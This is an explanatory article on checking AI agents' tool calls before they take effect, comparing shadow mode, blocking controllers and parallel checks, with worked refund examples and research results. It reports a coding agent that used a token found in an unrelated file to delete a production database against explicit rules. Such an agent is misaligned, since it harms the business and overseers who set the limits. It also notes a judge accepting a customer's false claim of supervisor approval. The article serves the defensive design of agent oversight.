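# Checking AI agents' decisions before they take effect: shadow mode and blocking controllers

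## What it means to check an agent's action before it takes effect

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools may read files, run shell commands, write to a database, send email or pay a refund. Each proposed call, together with its arguments, is an *action*. Most actions are harmless, but a few do irreversible damage, so some developers add a second component, the *verifier*, to judge the agent's actions while it works. The verifier can consist of fixed rules, a simulation or another model, and it outputs a *verdict* of allow, block or undecided.

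The software around the agent determines what happens after a verdict, and there are three common arrangements. In *shadow mode*, the software records the verdict and runs the action regardless, much as report-only modes in older software log a violation without stopping it. A *blocking controller* is a verifier that must approve an action before it can run. In a *parallel check*, the agent carries on while the verifier works, and the software withholds the action's effect, or keeps it reversible, until the verdict arrives. The same verifier, with the same rules and mistakes, can work in any of these arrangements.

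### The agent loop and the moment of commitment

A language model only produces text. In OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of how the company's coding agent works, each query to the model ends either in a final response or in a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the surrounding software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. With the places that matter for checking marked, one pass through the loop looks like this:

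1. The model proposes an action, for example a shell command.
2. The surrounding software receives the proposal as text. A verifier can stand here.
3. The software runs the action.
4. The effect becomes final. This is *commitment*: the moment when the effect reaches the outside world or when nobody can discard it any longer.
5. The result returns to the model, which proposes another action or stops.

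Steps 3 and 4 often happen at the same time, as when an agent sends an email. They can also happen far apart in time. A database can hold a change inside an open transaction and make it permanent later, and a shop can create a refund today and pay it tomorrow. A parallel check depends entirely on the time between the two steps.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects an agent to make two or three passes through its loop for a quick question about the files in a folder, and dozens of tool calls for a job such as restructuring a module and updating its tests. Its software kit for building agents lets developers attach their own code, called a "hook", at several points in the loop. One hook runs before a tool call and can block or modify it, and another runs afterwards and suits logging. A verifier can also run outside the agent's code, so that the same rule applies however a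 developer has built the agent. In *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, every tool call passes through a gateway between the agent and its tools, where a policy engine evaluates the call.

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are based on Claude's estimates from isolated calls, some of which may have been simulations. Even at 0.8%, or one call in 125, an agent that makes fifty calls per task would make an irreversible one every two or three tasks if such calls were evenly spread.

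### The deletion of a production database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent made such a call at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it hit a credential problem. In an unrelated file, it found an API token, which lets one program act on another service. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and the volume held the live production database.

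Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports founder Jer Crane's account that an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, with no request for confirmation. Rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records during the outage, which lasted more than 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data. PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, and when asked afterwards to explain its actions, the agent listed the rules it had broken.

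*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the provider's own account by Abdelwahab, shows how much the outcome depended on when the deletion was committed. A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API, the interface for programs, deleted it immediately with no way to undo it. Crane believed that the backups were gone too. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion cascaded in a way that made them look unavailable, while Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay, which gives a person or a check time to catch a mistake before the deletion is committed, without requiring a verifier.

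Patrick Lambert, a blogger who built his own phone assistant, argues in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (2026) that a rule in the prompt fails because the control and the actor "live in the same location", meaning the model weighs the rule against everything else in its training and context. In his assistant, the model can only queue a write, and the server runs it after he confirms it on his phone. His software treats every tool as a write unless it is labeled read-only.

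Lambert is probably right about PocketOS, but that conclusion depends heavily on the label. The agent there sent a raw web request with a key it had found, instead of using a deletion tool provided by its developers. A verifier attached only to the official database tools would have missed that request, since prevention requires a check on every route to the effect. Lambert's default would presumably have held calls to a general-purpose shell tool as well, but it would also have required confirmation for every shell command, including the harmless ones.

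### One refund under three arrangements

Suppose a customer asks a shop for a refund. The shop's customer-service agent looks up the order, finds that she paid $900, and proposes a refund of $900, but the shop allows the agent to refund at most $500. Assume, for illustration, that the verifier takes 0.8 seconds to check the proposal and the refund tool takes 0.3 seconds to issue a refund.

| Seconds after the proposal | Shadow mode | Parallel check | Blocking controller |
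|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The refund tool starts; the verifier receives a copy of the call | The tool starts to create a pending refund; the verifier receives a copy | The software holds the call and passes it to the verifier |
| 0.3 | The payment goes out: commitment | The refund is pending; the agent drafts its reply to the customer | The agent waits |
| 0.8 | Verdict: block. The software writes it to a log | Verdict: block. The software cancels the refund and discards the draft | Verdict: block. The tool never runs, and the agent receives a refusal |
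| Money paid | $900 | $0 | $0 |

In shadow mode, the shop goes $400 over its limit, and the check produces only one line in a log. That line has some value because it records what the verifier would have done on live traffic, but it arrives half a second after the money has gone. Even a verdict at 0.1 seconds would not stop the money from leaving, because nothing in the software acts on the verdict.

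The blocking controller and the parallel check can both stop a wrong refund, but they differ in the delay they add when the refund is correct. Suppose the verifier allows a $90 refund. In shadow mode, the customer has her money after 0.3 seconds. Under the blocking controller, the refund tool starts at 0.8 seconds and finishes at 1.1, and the agent is idle until then. Under the parallel check, the payment goes out at 0.8 seconds if its release is immediate, and the agent writes its reply in the meantime. The parallel check requires a payment service that can hold a refund as pending. The software must also hold back everything that depends on the refund. A message telling the customer that $900 is on its way is also an effect, and cancelling the refund does not unsend it.

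Amazon offers two of these arrangements as settings of a single product. The AWS policy engine has a LOG_ONLY mode, which evaluates each call and logs the decision without enforcing it, and an ENFORCE mode, which applies the same rules and enforces the decisions.

### Checking one run against a specification

Computer scientists call this kind of checking *runtime verification*. It compares one execution of a system, as it happens, with a specification, a precise statement of what the system may and may not do. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) contrast it with model checking, a way of proving a system correct in advance. Model checking determines whether a property holds on every execution that a model of the system permits, so a successful proof also covers runs that have not happened yet.

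For an agent, such a proof would need a model of everything the language model might propose and everything its tools might access or change. Runtime verification doesn't need this model. It works on a black box, a system observed only through its behaviour, and its verdict applies only to the observed run.

A monitor cannot always reach a verdict while a run is still in progress. Suppose the shop's rule is that refunds on one order never total more than $500, and the agent refunds $300. A monitor in Bollig's sense gives an inconclusive verdict, because the rule has not been broken but a later refund could break it. If the agent refunds another $300 on the same order, the verdict becomes "false", and no later action can change that. A blocking controller only checks whether the next action, added to the run so far, would break the rule, so it can allow the first $300 while the verdict on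 the whole run is still inconclusive.

Bollig also points out that no monitor, however good, can distinguish a faulty run from a faultless one if both produce identical observations. For example, a verifier that receives only the amount of a refund cannot tell an honest $400 claim from a fraudulent one. It needs the order record as well.

The specification can also be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example similar to the refund example, written in Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. The requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500. A verifier that applies the rule correctly will therefore block a refund of exactly $500, even though the requirement allows it.

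The information available to a check depends on when it happens. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, distinguishes three moments when a check can happen.

A check before execution examines the agent's whole plan and can reject it before anything has happened, but this requires a complete plan. In the refund case, the plan is hardly complete. It might be "look up the order, refund the customer, send a confirmation", and the $900 amount appears only after the lookup.

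A runtime check evaluates each action just before it runs, so it can use the actual amount of a proposed $900 refund but not the actions the agent will generate later. If the agent responds to a refusal by proposing two refunds of $450, a rule that applies to each refund separately allows both.

A check after the fact uses the finished trace, the full record of what the agent did. An auditor can find the two $450 payments in the trace and add them up, but only after the money has been sent.

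Of the 38 studies, 15 describe checks before execution, 8 at runtime and 6 afterwards; the checks in the other 9 have no fixed time. Although shadow mode prevents nothing, it belongs with the runtime checks because the verifier judges each action as the agent proposes it, without knowing what comes next. For the same reason, its record is a fair preview of a blocking controller. Dantas and colleagues also distinguish systems that observe and report a violation from systems that observe and intervene, and they point out that "runtime monitoring" tends to refer to both in the papers. It is therefore worth asking which one a vendor means when the phrase appears in a product description.

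### Counting a verifier's errors

A verifier can flag a harmless action or let a harmful one through. Suppose that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and that the verifier produces these counts, again invented:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

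The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that the verifier flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%). The *miss rate*, which some papers call the false negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that it lets through (10 of 100, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are harmful (90 of 288, or about 31%). So more than two-thirds of this verifier's flags are false alarms, even though it flags only 2% of harmless actions.

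The reason is that harmless actions are so much more numerous. If *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*].

If the number of harmful actions falls from 100 to 10 in 10,000 and the verifier stays the same, it will flag 9 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, and its precision will drop to roughly 4%. Precision drops only because the agent takes fewer harmful actions. A precision figure from one deployment is therefore a poor guide to precision in another where harm is rarer or more common. For the same reason, a buyer can't tell from a vendor's false positive rate what share of alarms will be real.

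Counting these errors requires first deciding how to treat undecided verdicts and what "harmful" means. Undecided verdicts have no column in the table. They count as flagged if the software holds the actions and as let through if it runs them. As for harm, if a manager had approved the $900 refund as an exception and the verifier had no record of the approval, the verdict "block" would apply the rule correctly but still be a false positive. The standard of harm must therefore be independent of the verifier's own rules, because a rule-based verifier measured against its own rules will score perfectly, including on the refund of exactly $500.

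## How a verifier reaches a verdict on a proposed action

Two verifiers with the same error rates can fail on quite different actions because they use different information. The simplest kind checks only the proposed call against a fixed rule, such as the shop's $500 limit. Others also use the conversation, look up facts that the agent never receives, or pass everything to a second language model.

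### Rules compiled from a written policy

Most organizations write their policies in prose, and somebody has to turn the prose into checks that a program can run. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that does most of this work before the agent starts. It has four passes:

1. The compiler splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It may only use conditions from a fixed list, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and a person has written code for each condition beforehand.
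3. Ordinary code tests whether each candidate can work at all, and repairs or rejects the ones that can't.
4. The compiler saves the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it.

The model reads the policy five times, and a rule is kept only if most of the runs produce it. For an airline's policy, 79 candidate rules were reduced to 10, largely because many were duplicates.

The tests in pass 3 catch rules that would not work. For example, a retailer's policy required the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. When Yu and colleagues switched off all these tests in a trial compilation of the airline policy, 8 of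 the 14 resulting rules could not function.

A finished rule specifies the tools it guards and one condition. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while the condition holds. For example, it can block changes to a flight while the cabin is basic economy. A "precondition" rule blocks a call until the condition holds, such as blocking changes to a booking until the customer has confirmed them. If the software has no record of the relevant fact, such as the cabin or the confirmation, a forbidden rule allows the call but a precondition blocks it. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for anything to do with consent.

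The verifier takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If an agent writes "the customer has approved this", that statement doesn't affect the verdict. This also protects the check when an agent has picked up false claims from a malicious document.

Yu and colleagues tested the ten rules on the airline part of τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Measured against a separate set of hand-written rules, 66.3% of the agent's state-changing calls broke the policy without the ten rules, and 2.6% did with them. The agent also made fewer such calls with the ten rules, 116 instead of 353. Even so, it solved 47.6% of its tasks on average, compared with 39.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

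A compiled rule is wrong when it is broader or narrower than the policy sentence it came from. The airline's policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, but it allows a customer to upgrade the cabin and keep the same flights. The same tool changes flights and cabins, so the compiled rule blocked upgrades too. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so they could not reveal it. A language model found it while reviewing the refusals. A clause with no rule is not enforced, and such gaps are harder to notice. The compiler found candidate rules in only six of the policy's eight sections.

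A rule can also match its policy and still block ordinary work. The rules for an agent that handles Slack messages required the user to have named the target of a message or the address of a web page. These rules stopped every attack in the test, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3% because much of that work involves following links and channels the agent finds along the way.

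Yu and colleagues compared a rule-based verifier with one that uses a language model. For the second, they built their own version of the verifier in *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), in which a model reads the conversation before every state-changing call. Both verifiers blocked actions on the same 50 airline tasks, with five attempts at each task.

| | Compiled rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
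| Average task success | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Verifier's model calls in 250 simulations | 0 | 347 |
| Mean wall-clock time per simulation | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |

The language model made simulations 74% longer. Neither difference in task success is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. For tasks solved in all five attempts, the 95% interval runs from 6 points worse to 18 points better for the language model, so it could still have a substantial advantage. The choice of model also matters, since the figure fell to 16.0% with a locally hosted model as the verifier. The rules needed a model only during compilation, which took 40 calls for this policy.

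### Simulating the action on a copy of the world

A verifier can apply every rule correctly and still lack the fact that decides the case. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The assistant finds three files with ordinary names and shares them all. One of them, the "Team Reference Sheet", is a headcount-planning document that HR put there temporarily and that only HR and management may read. Nothing in the request or the file listing indicates that the document is restricted.

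Wu and Gong call such an action *policy-invisible*. The user asked for it and it fits the conversation, but it breaks a rule because of facts the agent can't see. They gave five recent models 60 risky cases each, with a prompt that told them to be fast and not to ask unnecessary questions. The models broke the rules in 286 of the 300 runs. Adding the organization's general rules to the prompt reduced this to 122, but a rule about HR documents doesn't help much if nothing shows which documents are HR documents.

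Their verifier, Sentinel, has access to those facts. It keeps a *world model*, in this case a graph of the organization's people, documents, projects and groups, with labels such as "internal", "HR only" or "inactive". Suppose the agent has read an overview written for partners and an internal financial report, and the user now asks it to email a summary of both to Tom, who works at another company. Sentinel handles the email in five steps:

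1. *Translate.* It converts the email into proposed changes to the graph: data will flow from the overview to Tom, and from the report to Tom.
2. *Fork.* It creates a temporary layer on top of the graph.
3. *Mutate.* It adds the two flows to this layer and leaves the original graph alone.
4. *Check.* It tests seven *invariants*, conditions that must hold after any action. The overview passes. The financial report fails, because internal data may not flow to an outsider.
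5. *Decide.* It blocks the email.

Reading either document was harmless, and checking only the recipient's address would have found nothing wrong. Sentinel catches the problem because it records what the agent has read during the session.

The simulation covers only the effects that its designers wrote down for each tool. Sentinel never runs the email program or the deletion to see what happens, so it would presumably have missed the cascading deletion at PocketOS unless someone had included that effect in the translation.

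Wu and Gong compared Sentinel's verdicts with human reviewers' labels of what the agents had done in 599 runs. Sentinel matched the labels on 92.99% of runs, compared with 68.83% for a simple filter that searched the visible content for things like salary terms and sums of money. Sentinel flagged 5 of the 295 harmless runs (under 2%) and missed 37 of the 304 harmful ones (about 12%). A check took less than a millisecond on a graph of about 100 nodes, and the time depends on the number of proposed changes rather than the size of the graph.

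These results assume a complete world model. Wu and Gong built the benchmark and the graph together, and the graph contained every fact Sentinel needed. In a separate test, Sentinel caught every violation with the full graph, 87% on average after a tenth of the entities were randomly removed, and 52% after half were removed. It raised no false alarms at any level. An organization with patchy records would therefore see few violations in its log and might well conclude that its agents were following the rules.

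### A language model as judge

A language model can judge a proposed action without a list of conditions or a graph. In the design that Kang and colleagues tested, the judge receives the proposed call, the company's policy, a checklist for the tool and the conversation so far, including tool results. It marks each requirement as met or not met and returns a verdict of pass or block. If it blocks the call, it also sends the agent a short message about what is missing, for example that the agent has not yet offered the customer insurance. The judge does not check calls that only read data.

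The conversation matters because 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on what the customer said or what the agent looked up earlier. Kang and colleagues prove that no amount of computation makes up for leaving it out. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history before it, and *p* the probability that the call complies, given both. A verifier that receives only *A* must give the same score to identical calls, whatever came before. If the penalty is the squared error of its score, the lowest average penalty it can achieve is

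E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)].

The left-hand term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the right-hand term is the extra error from ignoring that history. Suppose an agent makes the same booking call in two conversations, but the customer has confirmed the booking in only one of them. Then *p* is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so the left-hand term is zero and the right-hand term is 0.25. Without the history, the best score for both calls is 0.5, and an allow-or-block verdict is wrong for one of them. This is a version of Bollig's point that no monitor can separate runs with identical observations. When Kang and colleagues removed the dialogue from the judge's input, the agent failed in all 104 simulations that required it to change a booking.

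This is a reason to read the history, which a rule-based verifier can also do, as the confirmation rule in NOMOS does. A language model adds tolerance for the many ways people phrase things. One rule that Yu and colleagues compiled recognizes a request by verbs such as "update" or "pay", and it refused a legitimate request to "add an event".

However, a judge can get simple facts wrong. Yu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 160 state-changing calls and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-written rules. The two disagreed on 77 calls, and in 30 of these the transcript shows that the judge was mistaken. For instance, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 were differences of interpretation, mostly about whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes. Yu and colleagues deliberately included many violations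 in the sample, so it shows what kinds of mistakes to expect but is not a good measure of how often they occur. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

A judge also reads text that other people have written, and some of it may be false. When no one tried to manipulate it, the agent with Kang and colleagues' judge correctly handled all 24 tasks that called for a refusal in all four attempts at each. When the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the agent did so for 21 of the tasks.

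Finally, the same judge may return different verdicts on identical input. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of outcomes changed when the researchers repeated a comparison of two models' answers without changing anything. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports much more stable verdicts on a different task, deciding whether agents had admitted that their work was incomplete. The judge assessed each of 774 runs eight times and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them. Neither experiment tested decisions about whether to allow an action, so to find out how stable a particular judge is, a developer has to run it several times on the same proposals.

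Designers can limit all these problems by calling the model less often. The verifier in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) settles most cases with deterministic checks, and it used its model judge for 3.1% of decisions. Some deployed agents run a fast model classifier before a slower one for similar reasons.

### Exact checks and approximate ones

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes *exact* checks from *approximate* ones. An exact check tests directly for the property that makes an action invalid, so it cannot flag a valid one. An approximate check compares the action with a reference that may be incomplete, and any gap in the reference can produce a false alarm. This distinction is more useful for predicting false alarms than the one between rules and models.

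Althoubi's main example is a verifier that runs three checks on shell commands. First, the shell's own parser reads the command without executing it and reports any syntax error. Second, the verifier looks up whether the program exists on the machine. Third, it compares the command's options with a list it extracted from the program's help text. The first two checks are exact, but the third is approximate because help texts leave things out and software sometimes misreads them.

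Althoubi tested the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 tools, of which 1,986 were valid.

| Checks in use | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false alarms in the full version came from the option check. In each case the tool accepted the option, but the verifier had failed to extract it from the help text.

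The 50% figure depends heavily on the benchmark's design. The benchmark contains four kinds of invalid command in equal numbers, and the exact checks catch every instance of two of them. Real agents may make these mistakes in other proportions. Four in five of the benchmark's commands are invalid, and real agents probably make far fewer mistakes than that. If only one in a hundred commands were invalid, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

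The bottom row of the table shows the effect of *abstention*, where the verifier gives no verdict when its evidence is poor. Here it abstains on options with a single dash and several letters, such as "-rn", because help texts often don't make clear whether these are valid. Abstaining lowered the false alarm rate by three points without reducing detection. But none of the invalid commands in the benchmark contained a bad option of this form, so the test could not have shown a reduction.

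Even exact checks have limits. The parser rejects an unfinished fragment of a command that would be valid once complete, and the program lookup misses shortcuts that a user has defined in the shell. More importantly, these checks test whether a command is valid, not whether it is harmful, so a well-formed request to delete a production database passes all three.

The same distinction applies to edits of source code. An agent can specify an edit by line number or by quoting the code to replace. Althoubi applied 640 edits to Python files that had changed slightly, as files can between when an agent reads them and when its edit arrives. After a shift of one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without any error message. Edits that quoted the code exactly were never applied in the wrong place, because the software refused any without a unique match.

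Exact matching rejects many edits that a looser match would have placed correctly. As a compromise, Althoubi's tool accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar to the quoted code and clearly better than the next candidate. It misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials. It applied 51% of the single edits to altered files. A permissive matcher applied 98% but put about 2% in the wrong place.

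### What to do with an undecided verdict

Of Althoubi's two tools, the command verifier allows doubtful commands, while the editing tool refuses doubtful edits. A verifier can instead report "undecided" and leave the choice to the surrounding software, which can then treat a doubtful refund differently from a doubtful file search.

A verdict can be undecided for different reasons, which call for different responses. The inconclusive verdicts that Bollig describes may become conclusive as the run continues. Sentinel returns "clarify" if the graph lacks a fact needed to check an invariant, or if an action breaks one of three softer invariants, such as the one against deleting an important email thread. Waiting doesn't help in these cases, because a person has to supply the fact or confirm the action. Wu and Gong counted "clarify" as letting the action through, and ten of Sentinel's 37 misses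 were "clarify" verdicts. A system that held such actions for review would have given a person the chance to stop those ten.

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, argue that a model with only two verdicts has to merge two questions: whether an action is harmful in itself, and whether this user would want it. They trained a small model to choose between execute, ask and refuse. If "refuse" is the most probable answer, the software refuses the action. Otherwise it computes

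*q* = *P*(execute) / [*P*(execute) + *P*(ask)]

and runs the action if *q* reaches a threshold that the operator has set. Suppose the model gives 60% to execute, 30% to ask and 10% to refuse. Then *q* is about 0.67. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 lets the action run, and one with a threshold of 0.8 sends it to a person. Moving the threshold exchanges needless questions for missed ones and never overrides a refusal.

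Models without this training do poorly at the three-way choice. The strongest general models Chen and colleagues tried agreed with the reference labels in roughly 70 to 73% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly about only 3.7% of the actions it should have run, but it ran more than 57% of those it should have asked about. A verifier can therefore have a low rate of interruptions simply because it rarely asks, even when it should.

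### The same verifier in shadow mode and in blocking

Sentinel's verdict depends only on the proposed call, the session so far and the graph, so it should be the same whether or not anyone enforces it. Wu and Gong checked this on 2,975 tool calls from 1,134 recorded runs. They ran Sentinel once on the completed records and once in a simulation of live use, in which it judged each call before execution. The verdicts matched on every call. Their accuracy figures from completed runs therefore apply equally when Sentinel blocks calls, as long as it receives the same calls.

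An agent that is refused a call tries something else, so a blocking verifier will often face calls that don't appear in recordings of an agent working without one. Yu and colleagues met this limit when they replayed compiled rules over such recordings. The replay exposed a bad rule for a phone company, which forbade requesting payment while a bill was overdue, even though an overdue bill is the reason to request payment. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs, but the replay could not show what the agent would have done after each refusal.

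A shadow verifier and a blocking controller also need the same inputs to reach the same verdicts. If the shadow verifier checks a queued action an hour late, someone may have relabeled a document in the meantime, and the recorded verdict may differ from the one a blocking controller would have given. A language model used as the judge can give different verdicts even on the same input.

A developer can also decide separately for each check in a verifier whether it blocks an action or only attaches a warning. For shell commands, Althoubi proposes that the syntax and program checks block and the option check only warns. That warning would have appeared on 7.0% of the valid commands in the benchmark.

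## Shadow mode: recording verdicts without acting on them

A developer who has just written a check for refunds rarely knows how many legitimate refunds it would stop. One way to find out is to run the check in shadow mode on live traffic before letting it stop any.

### What goes into the record

Shadow mode has four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action. The software copies the call, its arguments and any context the verifier needs, such as the order record.
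2. The software runs the action as it would without a verifier.
3. The verifier judges the copy.
4. The software logs the verdict beside the result of the action.

Steps 2 and 3 can happen in either order or at the same time. The agent must not receive the verdict, because a warning in its prompt could change what it does next. If the verifier crashes, the action still runs, but the log lacks an entry.

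For the $900 refund, a useful entry would contain the call, the verdict, the rule behind it, the version of the rules in force and the payment service's reply. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a rule-based verifier that stores a fingerprint of the current rule set with every decision. If the shop later raises its limit to $1,000, an auditor can still tell why the old verdict was "block". The shop can also add facts that were missing at the time, such as a manager's note that she had approved an exception.

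A shadow-mode log can itself become a risk. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an audit trail contains the same sensitive data that the checks are supposed to protect. They suggest keeping the verdicts separate from the contents of each step, so that auditors can read the verdicts but only people investigating an incident can open the contents.

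Engineers also use "shadow mode" to mean running a second copy of an agent, often a newer version, on the same requests as the live one to see whether it would propose different actions. The copy's tool calls must go to a test system or be discarded, or the customer might get two refunds. A shadow verifier instead judges the actions the live agent proposes, so a reviewer can compare each verdict with what really happened.

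### Permissive mode in Linux

The idea is much older than AI agents. SELinux is a security component of the Linux operating system that controls which programs may access which files. Red Hat's *Permissive Domains* explains that in permissive mode, SELinux allows every access but logs those it would otherwise have denied. In an example from Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains*, one log message records a denial, and the accompanying message about the same operation reads "success=yes".

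At first, administrators could only make the whole system permissive, so some switched off enforcement for every program to investigate one that was misbehaving. Red Hat later added permissive domains, which exempt a single process while SELinux keeps enforcing its policy on the rest.

A permissive mode log may not show how often something happened. According to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode*, SELinux logs each denial only once in this mode. That is enough to find a faulty rule, but a team estimating a false positive rate needs to count every occurrence.

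Similarly, a website can send its security policy in a report-only form, and the web browser then reports violations without blocking the content. Carmakers use the phrase "shadow mode" for driver-assistance software that computes what it would do while a person drives. This software is closer to a shadow agent than to a shadow verifier, because it chooses its own manoeuvres and engineers compare them with the driver's.

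### The two switches in Amazon's LOG_ONLY mode

Amazon's policy engine for agents has both a switch for the whole engine and a switch for each policy, and confusingly, both have a setting named LOG_ONLY. The engine switch chooses between ENFORCE and LOG_ONLY, and the policy switch between ACTIVE and LOG_ONLY. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how they combine:

| | Policy is ACTIVE | Policy is LOG_ONLY |
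|---|---|---|
| Engine is in ENFORCE | The policy can block calls | The engine only logs the policy's result; active policies still block |
| Engine is in LOG_ONLY | The engine only logs the policy's result | The engine only logs the policy's result |

The engine computes a decision from the active policies alone. It evaluates the LOG_ONLY policies on the same call but keeps their results separate. The gateway then applies the decision unless the engine itself is in LOG_ONLY.

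The engine switch suits a shop that has never enforced any rules and wants to observe them all at once. The policy switch lets a shop try out one new rule while still enforcing the old ones. This limits the main danger of shadow mode, which is that the shop knowingly lets flagged actions run. For example, a shop that already enforces a $500 limit could put a $200 limit in LOG_ONLY, and the $500 limit would still block a $900 refund during the trial.

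AWS guarantees that every call gets the same decision as if the LOG_ONLY policy did not exist. Switching a policy that grants permission to LOG_ONLY therefore removes that permission, because the engine denies any call that no active policy permits. For example, AWS offers a sample policy that permits refunds of less than $500. If a shop has that policy as its only permission for refunds and switches it to LOG_ONLY, intending to relax the limit and just watch, an enforcing engine will refuse every refund, including one of $90. To observe a limit safely, the shop needs an active policy that permits refunds in general and a LOG_ONLY policy that forbids the large ones.

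According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the engine evaluates each request before it allows access to the tool. AWS also specifies that the gateway evaluates LOG_ONLY policies before it returns the tool's response to the agent. A verdict can therefore come before the action takes effect without affecting it. A slow check here could presumably delay the agent even though it can't stop it. Moving the check to a queue avoids the delay, but the facts may change before the check runs.

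### Matches and decision flips

For each LOG_ONLY policy, the engine counts two things. A match is a call to which the policy applied. A *decision flip* is a call whose outcome would have been different if the policy had been active. Suppose the shop permits refunds in general, enforces its $500 limit and tries out a new rule that forbids refunds above $200:

| Proposed refund | Current decision | Does the new rule match? | Decision flip? |
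|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | Allow | No | No |
| $350 | Allow | Yes | Yes |
| $900 | Block | Yes | No |

The new rule matches the $900 refund, but the old limit already blocks it, so counting only matches would overstate how much the new rule would change. AWS therefore treats flips as the main signal for deciding whether to activate a policy, and takes a sustained count of zero flips to mean that activation won't block current traffic.

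However, a flip means a call would have been blocked if the shop is trying out a rule that forbids something, but would have gone through if the rule permits something. A high count for a rule that permits something may therefore be a reason to worry about missed harm.

The engine evaluates each LOG_ONLY policy with all the active policies but none of the other LOG_ONLY ones. If two new rules both forbid the $350 refund, each gets a flip, even though activating both would block only one refund. Adding up the flips therefore overstates their joint effect. A new prohibition can also override a new permission. Suppose no active policy permits store credit, but one LOG_ONLY policy permits it and another forbids it. The permission gets a flip on every store-credit call, yet if the shop activates both policies, the engine will still refuse store credit.

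At least in Amazon's scheme, two prohibitions that have no flips separately will have none together, because a single matching prohibition is enough to block a call. This isn't true of verifiers that add up suspicion. In the framework of Kaptein and colleagues, each policy *j* returns a probability π<sub>j</sub> that the proposed action violates it, and the engine combines these into a score

*v* = 1 − ∏<sub>j</sub>(1 − π<sub>j</sub>).

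If the violations are independent, the score is the probability that the action breaks at least one policy. Suppose the engine blocks actions that score 0.4 or higher, and three active policies each return 0.1, which gives a score of 0.27. Adding one new policy that also returns 0.1 raises the score to 0.34, and the engine still allows the action. Adding two raises it to 0.41, and the engine blocks the action. A team using this kind of score therefore has to test new policies in the combination it plans to enforce.

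A count of zero flips can also come from missing data. Amazon's engine sometimes evaluates the LOG_ONLY policies only partially, so the results for that call may lack entries. A separate metric counts these incomplete evaluations, and a team should check it before trusting a zero. The lists of matching and flipping policies stop at 1,000 entries per request, but AWS points to the metrics for complete totals.

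### Choosing a threshold from recorded scores

Some policies depend on a score. Amazon's guardrails, for example, can estimate how likely it is that a message contains violent content, and a policy can forbid the call if the score exceeds 0.7. To choose the threshold, AWS recommends starting with a reasonable guess in LOG_ONLY, collecting scores from production traffic, and having people label a sample of the calls as harmless or malicious. The team can then calculate how each possible threshold would have performed, choose one and activate the policy.

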